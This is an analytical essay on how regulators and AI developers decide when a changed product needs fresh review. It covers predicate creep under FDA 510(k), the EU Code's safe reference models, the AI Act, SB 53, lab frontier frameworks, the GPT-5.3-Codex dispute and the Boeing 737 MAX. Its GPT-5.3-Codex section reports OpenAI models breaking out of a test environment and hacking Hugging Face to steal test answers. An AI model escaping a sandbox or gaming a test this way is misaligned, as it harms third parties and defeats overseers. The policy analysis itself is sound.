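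Kim's main objection is that resemblance is weak evidence of how a machine learning model will behave. Two models can have the same design and training data and still learn different things. In one experiment Kim cites, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model called BERT, each time starting with different random values in its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. A hospital could learn very little about a successor like that from the earlier product's good record.

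Direct tests of the new model address much of this problem. If follicle software measures 500 new scans as accurately as experienced doctors do, it matters less that its predicate measured hearts. But the tests have to be good, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they are. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin, Jain and colleagues read the public summaries for 691 devices. Nearly half of the summaries did not give a study design, six reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that 510(k) passes such gaps from one generation of devices to the next.

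Recall studies offer some evidence of harm from this route, but less than its critics might expect. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

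*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw figures. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other differences. For a typical device, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

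Hardware explains part of the pattern. In the same data, makers had recalled 12% of products that combined software with a machine but only 2% of software-only products. Some of the recalls that Lin and colleagues list, such as those for a short-lived battery and a faulty scanner lock, had nothing to do with AI. One device accounted for 27 of their 113 recalls. Muehlematter and colleagues also found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI part.

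None of these studies compares AI devices that have close predicates with those that have distant ones. The drift is well documented, but the claim that it makes AI devices less safe is still mostly a prediction. Recalls may also miss the harm that matters most, because a hospital will notice a scanner that won't start but may not notice software that overlooks one more tumour in every thousand scans.

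### FDA's defence and its reforms

FDA agreed that the route needed improvement but rejected the Institute of Medicine's advice to replace it. It argues more broadly that patients are worse off when useful devices arrive late. In 2015 guidance on fully approved devices, it said that collecting some data after sale "improves patient access to safe and effective medical devices". Requiring a full trial for every new catheter would use money and reviewers that riskier products need more. The case for the route is strongest where the change is small and the earlier device has a long, well-recorded history.

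In 2018 the FDA announced a plan to publish a list of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, hoping to steer makers towards newer ones. But age is a poor measure of drift. A device compared directly with a good twenty-year-old product may be closer to it than a device linked to that product through a chain with a new predicate every two years. The median predicate for the 2024 AI devices was 2.2 years old, but this does not show how far the whole chain had moved.

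Since 2019, FDA has also let makers of some well-understood devices show that a product meets performance criteria published by FDA, instead of testing it against a chosen predicate. This approach is more promising because the criteria stay the same until FDA changes them, so a series of small declines cannot lower the standard.

In 2023 draft guidance, the FDA recommended avoiding predicates with unresolved safety problems or a recall caused by their design. Makers could still choose such predicates because the guidance was only advice. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, said that closing the loophole "requires Congressional action".

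### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The Code of Practice uses resemblance to reduce the work of assessing general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The rules are in its second appendix, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A developer compares its new model with a *safe reference model*, which has to meet three conditions:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
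- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as a *similarly safe or safer model* if it meets three more:

- the developer has looked for risks and does not foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general and dangerous abilities;
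- the developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. A model might be similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

If the model qualifies, the developer does not need outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release. It also does not have to give independent evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. It still has to assess the model itself, monitor it after release, report serious incidents and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

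These waivers could save a lot of work. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. At that rate, a team that tested 100 modest models one after another would be busy for about eight years and have no time for the dangerous ones. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

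### Whether a chain can form

The Code is stricter than 510(k). A developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including access to its weights, so it will usually have to use one of its own models. The comparison covers general ability as well as specific dangers, which rules out most new flagship models because they are more capable than their predecessors. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Under 510(k), the withdrawal of the ProteGen Sling placed no such requirement on the makers of meshes whose clearance traced back to it.

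The Code also seems to prevent long chains, because a new reference must have completed the full assessment, but this depends on what "full" means. Measure 1.2 describes four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, reduce them and start again. A similarly safe model also goes through these steps, but without the outside evaluation. Its developer could therefore argue that it has completed the full process and can serve as the next reference.

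The stronger reading of the Code is that a similarly safe model cannot become a reference. When a reference loses its status, the developer has to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that those parts had not been completed before. Signatories are also meant to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. But the Code doesn't state this restriction explicitly, and the AI Office could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that does.

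Suppose regulators tolerate increases of up to 2 points on a 100-point test of hacking skill. The first model scores 50 and has a full assessment. If each successor only has to resemble the one before it, the next five can score 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. The last model is then 10 points above the only one that outsiders tested. If every successor has to resemble the first model, none can score more than 52. Japan's certification scheme for security products guards against gradual increases like this in the same way.

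The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that cause no material increase in risk, and it does not set a tolerance in points. The exemption is sensible for a single comparison, since a tiny gain in translation should not require weeks of outside testing. But over a chain of comparisons, five minor increases could add up to one that is not minor.

Models from before July 2025 are another weak point, because they can serve as references without having had the Code's full assessment. Congress made a similar choice in 1976, when it let devices already on sale become predicates. The effect should be smaller for AI, because new flagship models are far more capable than the models of early 2025, so those older models cannot serve as their references. But a small, cheap model released today might be no more capable than one of the older models. Its developer could then avoid outside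 evaluation by comparing it with a model that outsiders had never evaluated under the Code.

No public evidence shows that any AI developer has built such a chain, but outsiders would have trouble finding one. Researchers could trace the hip and the mesh because FDA publishes many clearance summaries, which name the predicates. An AI developer names the reference model in its report to the AI Office, but doesn't have to publish a summary of that report if the new model qualifies as similarly safe.

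### What light benchmarks may miss

A short test can miss a small difference by chance. If a model answers half of 400 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 2.5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025). The standard error of the difference between two such models, tested on separate sets of questions, is about 3.5 points. A model that is truly 2 points better than its reference would score no higher than the reference about 29% of the time.

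A developer that ran five such comparisons, with new questions for both models each time, would have about an 81% chance of at least one favourable result. The Code makes it harder to pick out that result by requiring developers to report all relevant results and to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. Testing both models on the same, larger set of questions would also help.

Other gaps remain however many questions a test has. If both models score 99%, the test can't measure whether one is much better at harder work. A quiz on computer security may miss that a new model can keep working on an attack for ten hours when the old one stopped after one. Ability tests also provide little evidence about behaviour, such as whether a model follows instructions to stay out of a system. The third condition covers such differences only if the developer knows of them or has other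 reasons for concern, and a developer that runs only light tests will know of fewer.

Changes that look harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. A new model might be no better than its reference at finding software flaws or writing code, but much better at remembering what it has already tried. Together these abilities could make it a far more effective attacker. The ASR XL similarly combined features in a new way, although each feature had a precedent. A light benchmark could catch this if it included some complete tasks. The AI Office could also ask for a full outside evaluation of a few randomly chosen models that qualified for the waiver, and check how often the light tests had been right.

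## Deciding which changes reopen an approval

Makers keep changing products after approval, and some changes need another review. For medical software in the United States, the maker is the first to judge which ones do. It can follow FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a non-binding guide. Some of the guide's many hypothetical examples show how a rule about changes can influence design.

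### FDA's questions about a software change

A maker needs a new 510(k) clearance if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change in the intended use. Effects for the better count too. If a maker changes its software to reduce a known risk or to improve patients' results significantly, it will probably need a new clearance whatever else is true of the change. For anything else, it asks these questions in order:

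1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? If so, the maker probably need not submit it.
2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the most recently cleared device? If so, the maker probably need not submit it either.
3. Does it introduce or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? If so, the maker should probably submit it.
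4. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical functions or performance? If so, the maker should probably submit it.

If a maker finds no reason to submit a change for review, it tests the change as usual and releases it. If a test produces an unexpected result, the maker goes through the questions again. The maker must still submit a change that could have had a significant effect, even if the test results are good.

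The first question prevents much of the trouble that patching caused for cryptographic modules. A company that finds a security flaw in a scanner can fix it at once, provided it checks for side effects. If it adds a new feature in the same update, the exemption no longer applies, so companies have a reason to release security fixes separately. That is good practice anyway, since hospitals can then install a fix without having to learn a new feature.

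The answer to the second question depends heavily on how the specification is written. In two of FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser mixes new records about its chemicals with old ones. In the first, the programmers made a mistake in the code, so the repair returns the analyser to its specification and the maker only has to record the change. In the second, the programmers followed a badly worded specification, so the maker has to change the specification too and go on to the third question. A maker therefore benefits from writing a broad specification before the first clearance, perhaps including features it has not built yet. FDA seems to have foreseen this, because it stresses that makers should analyse the effects of adding such features later.

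The third question can discourage useful repairs. FDA describes a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The maker widens the tolerance to reduce false alarms, and its own analysis finds that the instrument's movement is still safe. FDA would still want a new 510(k), because the change alters a safeguard against serious injury. The maker might decide to live with the false alarms instead. In another example, a timer keeps a motor from getting hot enough to cause a minor burn, which does not count as serious harm. The fixes most likely to need review are therefore those that address the worst dangers. This is reasonable because a botched fix to a surgical robot could kill someone, but patients may wait longest for the most important repairs. FDA reduces the problem a little by letting makers release unrelated changes while one change is under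 review, and add a redundant safeguard where the cleared device already controlled the danger.

A maker that decides not to submit must record the change and its reasons. An FDA inspector can ask to see the file, and the agency may then disagree, but nobody outside the company needs to have read it before an inspection. In 2011, FDA tried to replace its 1997 guidance on changes. Companies protested that the number of submissions would grow exponentially, and Congress made the agency withdraw the draft the next year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). FDA still listed the 2017 software guidance as final in mid-2026. It has added a note to the companion guide for other kinds of change, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), telling makers to check its newer quality-management rules.

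### Six changes of 4%

Suppose a rule lets a company skip review for any change of up to 5%. The company issues six updates to an infusion pump, each of which raises the maximum delivery rate by 4%. None of the updates needs review, but 1.04⁶ ≈ 1.265, so the pump can now deliver fluid about 26.5% faster than the one the authority approved.

FDA has no such percentage test, but it guards against this kind of drift by requiring makers to compare each new version with the most recently cleared device rather than with the version before. In the example, the second update would put the pump 8.2% above the approved rate, so the company would have to submit it. Clearance would then make that version the new baseline. The pump could still keep drifting, as devices do through predicate creep, but it would have to pass three reviews to reach 26.5%.

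Percentages work for a delivery rate, but they don't help much when the changes are of different kinds. One update might raise the rate, another delay an alarm by two seconds, and a third move the stop button to a second screen. Each could be harmless alone, but a nurse facing all three might take too long to stop an overdose. FDA asks makers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, which is sensible but leaves a lot to the maker's judgement. Changes to AI models are even harder to assess, because a single round of fine-tuning can slightly change thousands of behaviours.

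### Vehicle software and its identification number

Carmakers that sell under type approval follow a more formal procedure. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that sets international vehicle rules, covers software updates, including those sent over the air after sale. An authority first audits the manufacturer's *software update management system*, its procedures for planning, checking and recording updates, and then assesses the vehicle type separately. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis, the manufacturer always needs proof ready of what software each type of vehicle is running, and of whether a given update has consequences for the type's approval.

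The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge an update, as it is under the FDA's rules, but it follows a procedure that an authority has already inspected. If the update affects the approval, the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. The management system's certificate lasts no more than three years, so the authority also gets regular chances to review how the manufacturer classified its updates.

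The regulation also provides for a software identification number, called an RXSWIN. The X stands for a particular UN regulation, so software relevant to braking has one number and software relevant to steering has another. According to the testing company UL, authorities require the number and the manufacturer defines it. A change to the brakes that required an extended approval would come with a new braking number, but a new navigation map would not. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval.

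The number may not reflect an important change, because the manufacturer updates it only after concluding that the approval needs extending or replacing. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that a change to the braking software is harmless, the car keeps its old number and passes inspection. A digital fingerprint of the software would reveal the change, but it would also differ after a spelling correction, so inspectors would soon learn to ignore it. The regulation partly solves this by making manufacturers record the software versions behind each number, so an auditor can find a wrong judgement later.

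Regulators are still deciding how the rules should work. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a working paper that interprets the amended regulation as requiring a number for every approval the manufacturer assesses when it updates cars already on the road, unless it plans no updates to the system that approval covers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 a working group was still discussing how long approvals stay valid and how to number approvals for software updates.

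### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems, so they also first decide whether a change is substantial, though an authority may later disagree.

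Suppose a company replaces the language model inside a tool that ranks job applicants. If the tool becomes less accurate than the company has declared, the change clearly affects compliance. But the new model might be better on average and worse for applicants with foreign qualifications. The company will discover this only if it tests that group separately, so a company that tests less will find fewer substantial modifications. The FDA's wording handles this somewhat better because it applies to what a change *could* do.

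The Act also has a grandfathering rule for systems already on the market. As adopted in 2024, Article 111(2) applies the Act to most high-risk systems released before 2 August 2026 only if their designs change significantly after that date. One recital treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

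In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and moving the cut-off to match. It also explained that if a provider had lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off, later units of the same model would also be exempt as long as the design stayed the same. The postponement would give companies more time to put products on the market under the old rules.

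A company could respond by freezing an old design. For example, a company that has sold a recruitment tool since 2025 might learn that the tool underrates people who took time off to care for children. Retraining the model would be the proper repair, but it might count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply to the product. Adding a few points to the score of anyone with a gap in their CV would be cruder but easier to present as a minor adjustment. The company might also do nothing. Aviation has a comparable rule for altered aircraft, the changed product rule, which gave Boeing a reason to keep the 737's old approval.

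Grandfathering is still fair to companies that built products before they knew the rules, and without it some would withdraw useful systems they could not afford to reassess. An end date would preserve most of that benefit while limiting how long companies gain from keeping a design frozen. The Act sets one for general-purpose models, giving providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. It sets no such deadline for private companies' high-risk systems.

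### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report, but not to obtain approval, before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Instead, it required large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

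Under this arrangement, lawmakers don't have to list every kind of change in advance, which they could hardly do, and outsiders can check a developer against its own published criterion. But the law sets no minimum, so a developer could choose a criterion that few updates would meet, or one so vague that a breach would be hard to prove.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would instead have required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' abilities. An annual review catches gradual changes without anyone having to decide which update was substantial, but a model can change a great deal in a year. The state then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's and to the same difficulty of deciding what counts as substantial.

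### Triggers that developers write for themselves

The newer of OpenAI's two published sets of criteria is in its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which the company names as its framework under California's law. For models that the EU's AI Act covers, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model's risks if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting those risks. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, riskier uses or connections to other systems, and a serious incident. The framework has no separate test for when a model becomes "substantially modified" under California's law.

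For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report, unless it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month or the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update. The first exception spares staff from revising a document that is about to become obsolete, but it depends on a planned release date, which can slip. The second compares the model with its state at the last update, so small changes can add up, much as they do under FDA's comparison.

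The older set is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as new features or permission to fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Because the rule covers more than training, a developer could not avoid it just by adding tools and leaving the weights alone.

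OpenAI's framework covers small updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and OpenAI does not say which earlier version to compare them with. Six modest updates that all went as expected could therefore go through without review, like the pump's. OpenAI also says that a model it fine-tunes or distils from one below its "High" danger level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. That would save a lot of pointless testing, but it gives OpenAI a reason to build on an old base model that has already passed. If OpenAI's staff disagree about whether the framework covers a model, its internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

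Two other laboratories tried numerical triggers. In October 2024 Anthropic required a full assessment when a model had four times the *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last fully assessed one, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both have since rewritten their policies. The time limits were useful because they applied even when each update was small. The compute triggers were harder to verify because outsiders cannot easily check effective compute.

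A developer could also make its changes less visible by keeping a model's name. None of these rules depends on the name, but journalists and researchers ask for a safety report when a new name appears and may not notice new weights under an old one. A public version number, like the one for vehicle software, would make such changes easier to notice. There is no evidence that any laboratory has planned its updates to avoid reassessment. Developers also have other reasons to make frequent small updates, which let them fix problems sooner and more easily trace new ones to the change that caused them.

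### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, a dispute over one line of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* became a possible test of California's AI safety law. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as having High ability in cybersecurity. For models at that level, the framework lists safeguards against *misalignment* (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken its own framework, which the law obliges it to follow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that fines could reach millions of dollars.

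OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its experts agreed. In the system card published with the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

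The framework gives some support to both sides. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI could fairly answer that the safeguards exist to deal with the risk described beside them. But the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards, in another table, when a model has both long-range autonomy and High ability in any tracked area, so the line on cybersecurity would add very little if it also required both. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems somewhat more natural, though not so clearly that OpenAI's must be in bad faith.

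The facts about the model were uncertain too. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that an American government institute had seen the model keep making progress on difficult security work for tens of hours. This suggests long-range autonomy, but the model was working on an assigned problem, not running an attack without direction. OpenAI was monitoring its own staff's use of the model, but it acknowledged that it reviewed actions after the fact and that this would not meet the standard for a report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project's reading was right, the company had probably not met its own requirement.

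The group's better argument was that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. A company that discovers an ambiguity when a product is ready to ship has a strong incentive to choose the reading that lets it ship. Such safeguards can use substantial compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's later monitoring at about 20% of compute.

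California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and nobody had reported a penalty by July, when the dispute resumed. That month OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted the Midas Project's founder as saying that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were. The incident doesn't establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier.

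By August OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a first for the company. The 2025 framework says that OpenAI will halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Neither that promise nor the disputed line about misalignment is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document OpenAI now designates under California's law, so breaking them might no longer violate that law. OpenAI says that its older framework sometimes goes beyond legal requirements, and there is no evidence that it separated the two documents to escape the dispute. But a developer that writes its own trigger can also move it from a binding document to a voluntary one.

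### A wait before a "much stronger" model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

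Any such law would need to define "much stronger", and the choice of baseline would matter as much as it does for an infusion pump. Suppose the threshold were Anthropic's old figure of four times the effective compute, and a developer released a model every three months with three times the effective compute of the last. If the law compared each model with the one before, the developer would never have to wait. But if it compared each model with the last one that had gone through a waiting period, the developer would have to wait at the second new model, which would have nine times the effective compute.

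The longer the wait, the more a developer gains by avoiding it. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every 120 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its newest model out of research for half to three quarters of the time. A 14-day wait would do so for about 12% of the time. The longer wait gives outsiders a real chance to find problems, but it also gives developers a much stronger reason to split one large improvement into several that each fall below the threshold.

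Compute would be the easiest measure to apply but, like the legal compute limits, it would miss gains from new tools or longer reasoning. Scores on difficult tests would show some of those gains, unless the old model already scored close to full marks. The most relevant measure would be how much faster a team of researchers works with the new model than with the old one. But to measure that, the developer would have to let the model do research while the law forbids it. Lawmakers could allow a trial on past projects with known results, as long as nothing from the trial is used in the next model.

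They would also have to define "helps". A new model can write training code, generate training data, grade another model's answers or suggest experiments for a person to run. If the wait covered only code, a developer could use the model to produce data instead. But if it covered every kind of help, it might also stop the model from finding safety flaws in its successor, which most people would want it to do from the first day.

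## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design chosen to keep an old approval

The United States first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967, and fifty years later Boeing was still extending that approval to new versions. Two planes of one such version, the 737 MAX, crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Investigators obtained emails, meeting notes and contract terms showing how the wish to avoid extra review and training affected the design. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it using about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

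### Why Boeing kept the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that it said would use up to 15% less fuel. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that the right answer was probably a completely new small aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Those figures cover all development costs, so lighter certification explains only part of the difference.

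Updating an old aircraft has advantages. Airlines had flown 737s for decades, so mechanics knew how the parts wore out and pilots knew the controls. A new aircraft would have arrived only towards the end of the decade, and airlines would have burned more fuel in the meantime. A new design can also bring new dangers. Authorities grounded Boeing's newly certified 787 in January 2013 because its batteries had caught fire. US accident investigators found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission.

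### The changed product rule

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, and an amended type certificate extends that approval to a changed version. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the agency adopted the changed product rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. The rule is meant to stop an old approval from preserving old safety standards indefinitely.

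Under the current text, the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, a change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the maker applies. Until 2012 the wording covered the whole changed product, but the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed it to the change and those areas. For airliners, an older standard can still apply in three situations:

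- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the part in question;
- meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier changes to the design. If a feature is so unusual that existing standards do not cover it properly, the FAA sets special conditions, so calling a feature "new" can lead to extra requirements. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) explains that the maker needs an entirely new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost everything again.

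Boeing listed 201 differences between the MAX and the previous version, the 737 NG. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change, so current standards applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. After the crashes, an FAA web page described the same differences as "minor".

### Certifying the aircraft and training the pilots

People often confuse certifying the MAX with deciding how much training its pilots needed. These were separate decisions by different parts of the FAA.

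| | Certifying the aircraft | Training the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the changed design meet the standards that apply to it? | What must a 737 NG pilot learn before flying the MAX? |
| Boeing's aim | An amended certificate, with some exceptions | "Level B" training, such as a computer course, with no simulator |
| FAA's decision | Amended certificate in March 2017 | Provisional Level B finding in August 2016 |

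An aircraft could get an amended certificate and still require simulator training. Boeing wanted to avoid the training because simulators were scarce and airlines would have had to pull thousands of pilots from their schedules.

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Boeing would also pay for any pilot training that took more than ten hours or required a simulator. The committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, but that total is correct only if it includes 115 planes that Southwest had an option to buy. For the 280 planes Southwest had received or firmly ordered, the figure is $280 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have been about 7% to 8% of that.

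The two leaders of the MAX programme told investigators that they were largely unaware of the contract, so the programme's documents are better evidence of what influenced the engineers. A 2013 presentation listed training no higher than Level B as one of the "Ground Rules". The following year an employee warned that adding certain cockpit alerts could endanger that goal. Boeing also left out a backup way of calculating airspeed, partly because of its cost and because it might require simulator training.

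In July 2014 Boeing announced that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision. FAA training specialists had doubts, and in May 2015 they named six systems that might require more training. The software later involved in both crashes was not among them.

### The exception from modern crew alerts

Since 1982, most newly certified airliners have had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 NG did not have one, and its alerts did not meet the current standard. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. They planned to seek an exception by arguing that compliance was impractical, and wanted the finance department's help on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA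 granted the exception.

Boeing had a reasonable argument for keeping the cockpits alike, because two different alerting systems could confuse pilots who fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon. But if an authority counts retraining as a cost of compliance, the case for an exception becomes stronger as more people learn the old system. A successful design could then avoid a new safety standard largely because it has been used for so long.

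### How larger engines led to MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 to sit low, at a time when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews loaded bags by hand. The engines on the 737 NG had only 17 inches of ground clearance, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust could push an already raised nose higher. In one certification manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, but the rules required a smooth response. Boeing considered small vanes on the wings, found they did not solve the problem, and used software instead.

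The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor near the nose reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The first version activated only at high speed and in manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

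In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the stronger version, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

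The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down, and push it down again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had already put a safer version on a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation with limited force, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

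### "An addition to Speed Trim"

The 737 already had a system called Speed Trim, which also moved the stabiliser automatically. In May 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of it. An entry in their tracking system began, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The cost would come from changing manuals and training. An email summarising the discussion warned that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact".

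Boeing decided to call the system MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf approved the plan.

The description was technically correct. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA and called it new, and the committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that MCAS did not get a detailed review because Boeing had presented it as a change to Speed Trim that would rarely activate. None of the 88 papers that the FAA and Boeing wrote on particular certification issues for the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

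On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior Boeing managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud charges in 2022.

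Boeing's chief executive told Congress that the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with details of its systems. That is a sensible aim for a manual, since pilots need to find instructions quickly. But pilots who did not know about MCAS would have found it harder to work out why the nose kept dropping.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. The assumption followed accepted FAA guidance. Partly because of it, Boeing did not rate the failure as severe enough to require a second sensor.

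Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer than four seconds to respond. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". One response doesn't establish how long most pilots would take, but this pilot didn't face the other alarms that a failed sensor can set off. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four employees authorised to act for the FAA worked on those documents or received copies. The committee found no sign that any of them told the agency, though no rule specifically required them to.

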